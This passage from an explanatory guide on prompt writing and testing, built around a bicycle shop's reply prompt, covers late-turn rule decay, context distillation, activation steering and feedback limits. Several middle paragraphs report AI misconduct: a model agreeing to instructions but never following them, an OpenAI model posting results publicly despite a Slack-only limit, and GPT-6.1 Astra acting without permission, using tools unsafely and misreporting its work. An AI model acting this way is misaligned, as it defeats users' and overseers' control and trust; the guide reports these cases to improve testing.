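Average accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by 26 per cent with one rule, by 38 per cent with three rules from the start, and by 63 per cent when the second and third rules were added later. Part of that last drop is because the model had three rules to follow in the final turn and only one in the first. But once all three rules were in place, accuracy was also lower than in conversations that had started with all three. For Gemini, the drop was at most 12 per cent with one rule, 25 with three from the start and 40 when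 they were added gradually. The strict judge probably lowered scores throughout, but is unlikely to explain why they kept falling.

When a new rule replaced an old one, accuracy returned to roughly its starting level and then declined faster than before. A developer of a chat product should therefore test late turns as well as the first, and should put the standing rules in the system prompt from the beginning instead of adding them as problems come up. This decline matters less for the bicycle shop, which sends mostly single replies.

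A late failure can have several causes. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes a model that has lost track of a rule from one that retains it but breaks it under ordinary social pressure from the user. A tester can often tell them apart by asking the model to repeat the rule. With agents, the rule may no longer be in the text. Software often summarises an agent's earlier work to save space, and *Governance Decay* (2026) found that the summary can leave out a rule the agent had been following reliably, after which the agent does what the rule forbade.

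Testers should check what an agent does rather than rely on what it says. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes sessions in which models were told how to work through a set of files. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, agreed to the instruction in all ten sessions but never followed it, so a test based only on its replies would have recorded full compliance.

### Missing from the prompt or disregarded

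If a reply offers a free inspection, either the line about the shop's inspection fee was missing from the prompt or the model didn't follow it. The two failures look the same to the customer but need different fixes. The owner should first check the text the model received, since a line in the original file may have been lost on the way. If the line is missing, the fix is to add it.

If the line is in the prompt, the owner can run the same emails with and without it. If 60 per cent of replies offer a free inspection in both cases, the line has no effect, and the owner might reword it or remove some of the rules around it. If the line cuts the offers from 60 to 5 per cent, the model is following it imperfectly. The owner can try running the line without the other rules to see whether they are causing the remaining failures, but repeating the instruction more firmly may not remove them.

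OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how an internal model that could work alone for very long periods broke a limit stated in its prompt. During an evaluation on a public programming benchmark, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and posted its results publicly, despite restrictions meant to block outside access.

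More detail in the prompt might not have prevented this, because "only to Slack" already excludes GitHub. Telling the model to ignore the benchmark's instructions on submitting results might have helped, as the override clauses did in McCauley and colleagues' test, but the prompt's writer would have had to foresee the conflict. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions improved their behaviour.

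Earlier models had not posted to GitHub, but only because they gave up when they couldn't get past the restrictions. A test that checked only for public posts would have passed them, and the developer might have concluded that the instruction worked. A more capable model can therefore break a rule that its predecessors seemed to follow. To guard against this, a tester can count failed attempts to break the rule as well as successful ones.

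Reports from September 2026 about GPT-6.1 Astra describe a broader problem of the same kind. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

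The model had also become less likely to stop before a task was finished, so it would have scored better on a test that measured only completed tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The press reports don't include failure rates or the prompts, so some of these cases may involve limits that nobody had stated. But OpenAI found the model worse than its predecessor, so vague prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

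### What to test again after a change

When the model changes, the prompt's owner should repeat the whole test, including requirements the prompt doesn't mention, because an updated model can fail those even when it still meets the stated ones. The owner should also retest the one-line request, since a better model may no longer need the expanded prompt. Developers can't always avoid retesting by staying with the old model. The three older models in Arize's comparison were due to be retired a month after Arize tested them.

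Editing one line of a prompt can also affect whether the model meets unrelated requirements. After adding a rule about electric bicycles, the owner should check the emails the rule was written for, then warranty claims and other serious cases, and then a sample of everything else. If the prompt is used in long conversations, the owner should also recheck the late turns.

Past failures make good permanent tests. OpenAI turned the incidents with its long-running model into new evaluations and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. Each round of testing also needs some new emails, because people will have revised the prompt to pass the old tests.

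If the judge model changes, the owner should run the new judge on the 100 hand-labelled replies before comparing scores. Replacing a judge that rejects 12 per cent of good replies with one that rejects 2 per cent would raise the prompt's score by almost ten points, even though the emails would be no better.

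## Deciding when a prompt is the wrong means

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop has put the inspection fee in the prompt, reworded the line and removed the rules around it, but one reply in twenty still offers a free inspection. Another rewrite may not help. The owner could show the model examples instead, or change the model itself.

| Method | What the person supplies | Can people read and edit the result? | Does it carry over to a new model? |
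|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | A description in words | Yes | Usually, but it needs retesting |
| Examples in the prompt | A few inputs with good outputs | Yes, though the rule behind them stays unstated | Usually, but they need retesting |
| Soft prompt | Labelled examples and access to the model's internals | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Examples, ratings or a prompt to imitate | No | No, but the training data does |
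| Activation steering | Texts with and without the desired quality, and access to the internals | Only its strength is easy to adjust | No, but the texts do |

Activation steering adds numbers to the model's hidden layers while it generates text. As *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out, the effect is local and reversible, so a developer can restore the original model by switching the steering off.

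Even plain text that helps one model can fail to help another. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a model write notes on what it had learned from solving mathematics problems. The notes helped that model but could lower the scores of smaller models in the same family.

### Conditions that a prompt can't impose

In 2022 Adam Jermyn, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some requirements can't be expressed in a prompt. He treated a language model as a probability distribution over texts of a fixed length. Getting a certain kind of text then means sampling from that distribution under a condition, for example that readers will rate the text as positive. A prompt can only impose the condition that particular tokens appear in particular positions. It can fix the first four words as "Mary had a little", but no choice of fixed tokens is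 equivalent to "readers will rate this as positive" or "this never involves violence".

Fine-tuning can come closer. Suppose a reward r(x) measures how positive readers find a text. Training raises the average reward, minus a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, which keeps the new model from drifting too far. If training finds the best possible compromise, the new distribution is

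π′(x) ∝ π(x)e^(r(x)/β),

where ∝ means that the probabilities still need scaling so that they add up to one. Say one text in ten is positive, and positive texts earn a reward of 1 and all others 0. With β at 0.25, the odds of a positive text rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and positive texts now make up 86 per cent of the output. If a cheerful letter was twice as likely as a cheerful poem before, it still is. A smaller β brings the share closer to 100 per cent, and so closer to the condition itself.

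Fine-tuning can also imitate any prompt, if the reward is large for texts that have the prompt's tokens in the right places. But training can make rewarded texts more common only if the model sometimes produces them during training. Jermyn's example is a text that begins with the factors of a very large number, which a model would almost never produce by chance. He concluded that fine-tuning suits properties that are easy to judge and not too rare in the original model's output.

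Jermyn also warned that nobody knows how such conditions generalise. A model rewarded for positive text might write as if people were kinder than its earlier training suggested, or as if the law restricted what people may put in writing. Both fit the ratings. The first would make stories of people helping each other more likely, but the second might make them rarer, because it implies a society with little trust. He thought this ambiguity dangerous, since a developer who checks only the rewarded texts can't tell which version the model has learned.

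### Simply stating the wish

One reader objected that a prompt can elicit a chess game by announcing one and giving the first move. Jermyn agreed that chess was a poor example but stood by his other one, "never involves violence". The reader also mentioned evidence that soft prompts match fine-tuning on large models, and suggested that people may not be good at designing prompts yet. Jermyn replied that soft prompts don't fix any words of the text and come from the same kind of training as fine-tuning. He seems right, and this is why soft prompts share most of fine-tuning's drawbacks.

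Models trained to follow instructions are a bigger problem for Jermyn's argument, because anyone can now write "keep it positive". Mathematically, this prompt still only fixes some tokens, but the developer's fine-tuning has made positive text likely to follow them. The developer has done the kind of training Jermyn thought necessary, once for all users, who can then choose a condition in words. SAMI trained a model to make this connection between written principles and answers.

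His argument still applies to the word "never". A condition, as he uses the term, holds for every text, but McCauley and colleagues found that models sometimes fail to follow a stated wish. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee "never" either, because the formula makes unwanted texts less likely without reducing the probability of any of them to zero.

The ambiguity Jermyn warned about also affects stated wishes. A model told to keep it positive might not mention that a customer's frame is cracked. Unlike a reward, though, the instruction is a sentence the owner can read and correct, for example by adding "but always report safety faults".

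### Training a prompt into the weights

A long system prompt uses computing time on every message, and users may get the model to reveal it. Developers can avoid both problems by training the model to behave as if the prompt were there, a method called context distillation.

Anthropic introduced the technique in 2021. Its researchers wrote 14 sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and found that placing them before a query made a model favour that kind of answer. They then trained a new model to match, without the dialogues, the predictions the original model made with them, by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions. The new model did about as well on their test as the prompted model.

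Two years later, Jesse Mu, Xiang Lisa Li and Noah Goodman proposed gist tokens, a compromise between keeping the prompt and training it into the model. They trained a model to condense a prompt into its internal states at a few special tokens by preventing later tokens from drawing on the prompt directly. A developer can store and reuse those states, and can condense new prompts without further training. But people can't read the condensed version, and it works only with the model that produced it.

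Recent context distillation methods train the model on its own answers. In Ye and colleagues' method, a student model answers a question without the prompt. A frozen teacher, usually the same model with the prompt in place, then calculates how likely it was to write each token. Training makes the tokens the teacher favours more likely and the others less likely. The older method trains the student on answers the teacher wrote, so the student isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under each method, using prompts that an optimiser had written for medical questions and for spotting harmful text.

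| Task and model | No prompt | With the prompt | Trained on the teacher's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
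| Safety, Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The students beat the prompted models they were imitating. Ye and colleagues found the same in mathematics and games, and attribute it to the additional questions the student practises on. Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, but learning from its own answers seems to protect it. After learning the safety prompt this way, a small Qwen model scored about the same on medical questions as before, and roughly 4 points higher than one trained by the older method.

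The bicycle shop could do this with its prompt and its 2,000 old emails, without writing any replies. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) lists this as a main attraction of context distillation, because developers can make many specialised models without collecting data for each. But the student learns only what the prompt contains. If the prompt lacks the line about the inspection fee, training will carry the omission into the weights, where it is harder to correct.

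A prompt may also be hard to change once it has been trained into a model. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave distilled models their original prompt back. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups, and the models got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the prompt. The usual training objective covers only the model's behaviour without the prompt, so nothing keeps its behaviour with the prompt stable. Adding a penalty for answering differently in the two cases made such reversals less common in 12 of the 14 set-ups, by 7.2 percentage points on average. To change a distilled prompt, a developer should therefore edit the saved text and train again from the original model, instead of adding corrections on top of the distilled one.

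### Controlling the hidden layers

Researchers have since tested Nick Cammarata's expectation that control of the hidden layers would replace prompts. In the simplest kind of activation steering, they run a model on texts that contain a concept and on texts that don't, then subtract the second set's average activations from the first's. This gives a list of numbers, z, that represents the concept. While the model writes, they add αz to the activations at one layer, where α sets the strength. An α that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the text incoherent.

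*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two small Google models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a prompt from a short description of the concept, so the test includes a simple expander.

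Prompting scored highest, averaging 0.894. Three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741, and the best form of steering scored 0.543. Subtracting averages scored 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, scored 0.165. Many researchers had hoped to use them for steering. The trained methods had up to 144 examples per concept, but another model wrote these from the same kind of short description, so no method had more information from a person than any other.

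Later work narrowed the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering methods with a better objective and got much closer to prompting on models of up to 27 billion weights. When the aim was to suppress a concept, their method also kept working under adversarial messages that made a prompt fail. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels had held sparse autoencoders back. With better labels, the autoencoders came close to one of the fine-tuning methods but were "still not fully competitive with prompting". They add that the comparison can seem unfair because the models had been trained to follow instructions. It may be unfair as a scientific comparison, but someone choosing a method can use that training without extra work.

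The best case for Cammarata's view comes from Heyman and Vandeputte's *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). They measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found a strong effect at some tokens and hardly any at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate the uneven pattern, using only cases where the prompt had worked. On AxBench it beat prompting by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one, though the smaller model's answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

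Their results were mixed on instructions about format and language. The best version of their method beat the prompt on two of four models, both times by less than two percentage points, and lost by almost 14 on Gemma-2-9B, the largest. One difficulty is that a steering vector for "divide the answer into sections" doesn't specify how many sections, which a prompt can do in one word. Combining the two methods produced much higher compliance than either alone. Compliance was 61.8 to 85.7 per cent with only a prompt and 85.5 to 93.1 per cent with the best version of steering added, although the text became less coherent on three of the four models.

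Steering a model through its hidden layers hasn't replaced prompting, and the most successful steering method is trained to imitate prompts. All these tests used fairly small open models. In both comparisons that included two sizes of the same model, prompting did better relative to steering on the larger one, so these results give no reason to expect steering to beat prompting on the much larger models most people use. Customers of commercial models usually can't access the hidden layers anyway.

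### Whether training escapes the bottleneck

Fine-tuning can draw on far more material than anyone would put in a prompt, but most of the information about what people want still has to come from people. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the reasoning of the capacity theorem to human feedback. A person's real values lead to a judgement, which the person expresses as feedback, such as a rating. Information can be lost at either stage, so the capacity of the whole process is at most that of the narrower stage. Cao expects the narrower stage to be judgement more often than expression.

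The resulting floor on the error has the same form as in Mguni and colleagues' theorem, with C in place of the limit on what a prompt conveys. If there are 1,024 equally likely targets and the feedback carries 2 bits, the learner is wrong at least 70 per cent of the time. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so Cao concludes that more labels alone can't bring the error below the floor. Once training has used up the real information about people's values, further training fits the model to the raters' habits instead, which Cao suggests may help explain why models flatter people.

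This conclusion depends on an assumption in Cao's model that the learner gets one piece of feedback about each target, and that every example has a newly drawn target. That describes a series of strangers who each want something different and each answer one question. The bicycle shop's owner has one set of wishes and can answer many questions about it. Five answers of 2 bits each could carry 10 bits, and the formula would then no longer rule out a perfect result. Asking more questions doesn't help if the owner makes the same misjudgement every time, which was Wentworth's worry about labels.

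Cao also derives an upper limit on the error, but it is very loose. With 2 bits per signal, the capacity term allows the true error to exceed the training error by 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, no matter how many examples there are. The work is theoretical, and Cao leaves measuring the capacity of real feedback to future work.

Ratings are a slow way to tell a model what you want. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) estimates that human feedback carries about one or two bits per comparison, whereas the instruction "answer in Welsh" could carry about 20. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit, so someone who could only pick the better reply would need at least 20 choices to convey as much, and would first have to wait for a Welsh reply to appear.

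Written feedback can teach a model more efficiently. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training a reward model, which scores answers, to grade as an expert would. In one experiment, the reward model recovered about 80 per cent of the performance gap whether it learned from the expert's comments alone or from the comments, reasoning and scores together. The comments-only version was meant to resemble what human experts could realistically provide, so the result still needs to be confirmed with real experts.

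Training avoids the bottleneck for wishes that many people share, because a developer can collect millions of judgements once, and every user then gets better defaults without writing anything. For a wish that only one person has, that person must still supply the information, whether as training data or in a prompt, and writing a sentence is often the quickest way.

### Choosing a method

A written prompt is the best place to start if the owner can say what they want in a few lines, as with an inspection fee. It remains the best choice if what they want changes often or the shop expects to switch models. Examples are better when people recognise a good output but struggle to describe it, as with the tone of a reply. The examples should differ in everything that doesn't matter, or the model may copy an irrelevant feature they share. If a rule and an example would convey the same thing, the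 rule is easier to check.

Training is worth considering when a task is stable and runs many thousands of times, and the model still fails a proper test after trying a better prompt and good examples. The developer also needs plenty of realistic inputs and either a prompt worth imitating or a score that people trust. They must be willing to repeat the work for each new model. Activation steering suits a narrower case, where a developer has an open model and wants more or less of a single quality. It will probably work best together with a prompt.

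Whatever the method, a person still has to check the output when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, when the cases are too rare to test, or when the owner can only recognise an error on seeing it. The shop's owner wouldn't have to read every reply, though, because a simple program could hold back any that mention an inspection, a refund or a warranty for approval and send the rest automatically.
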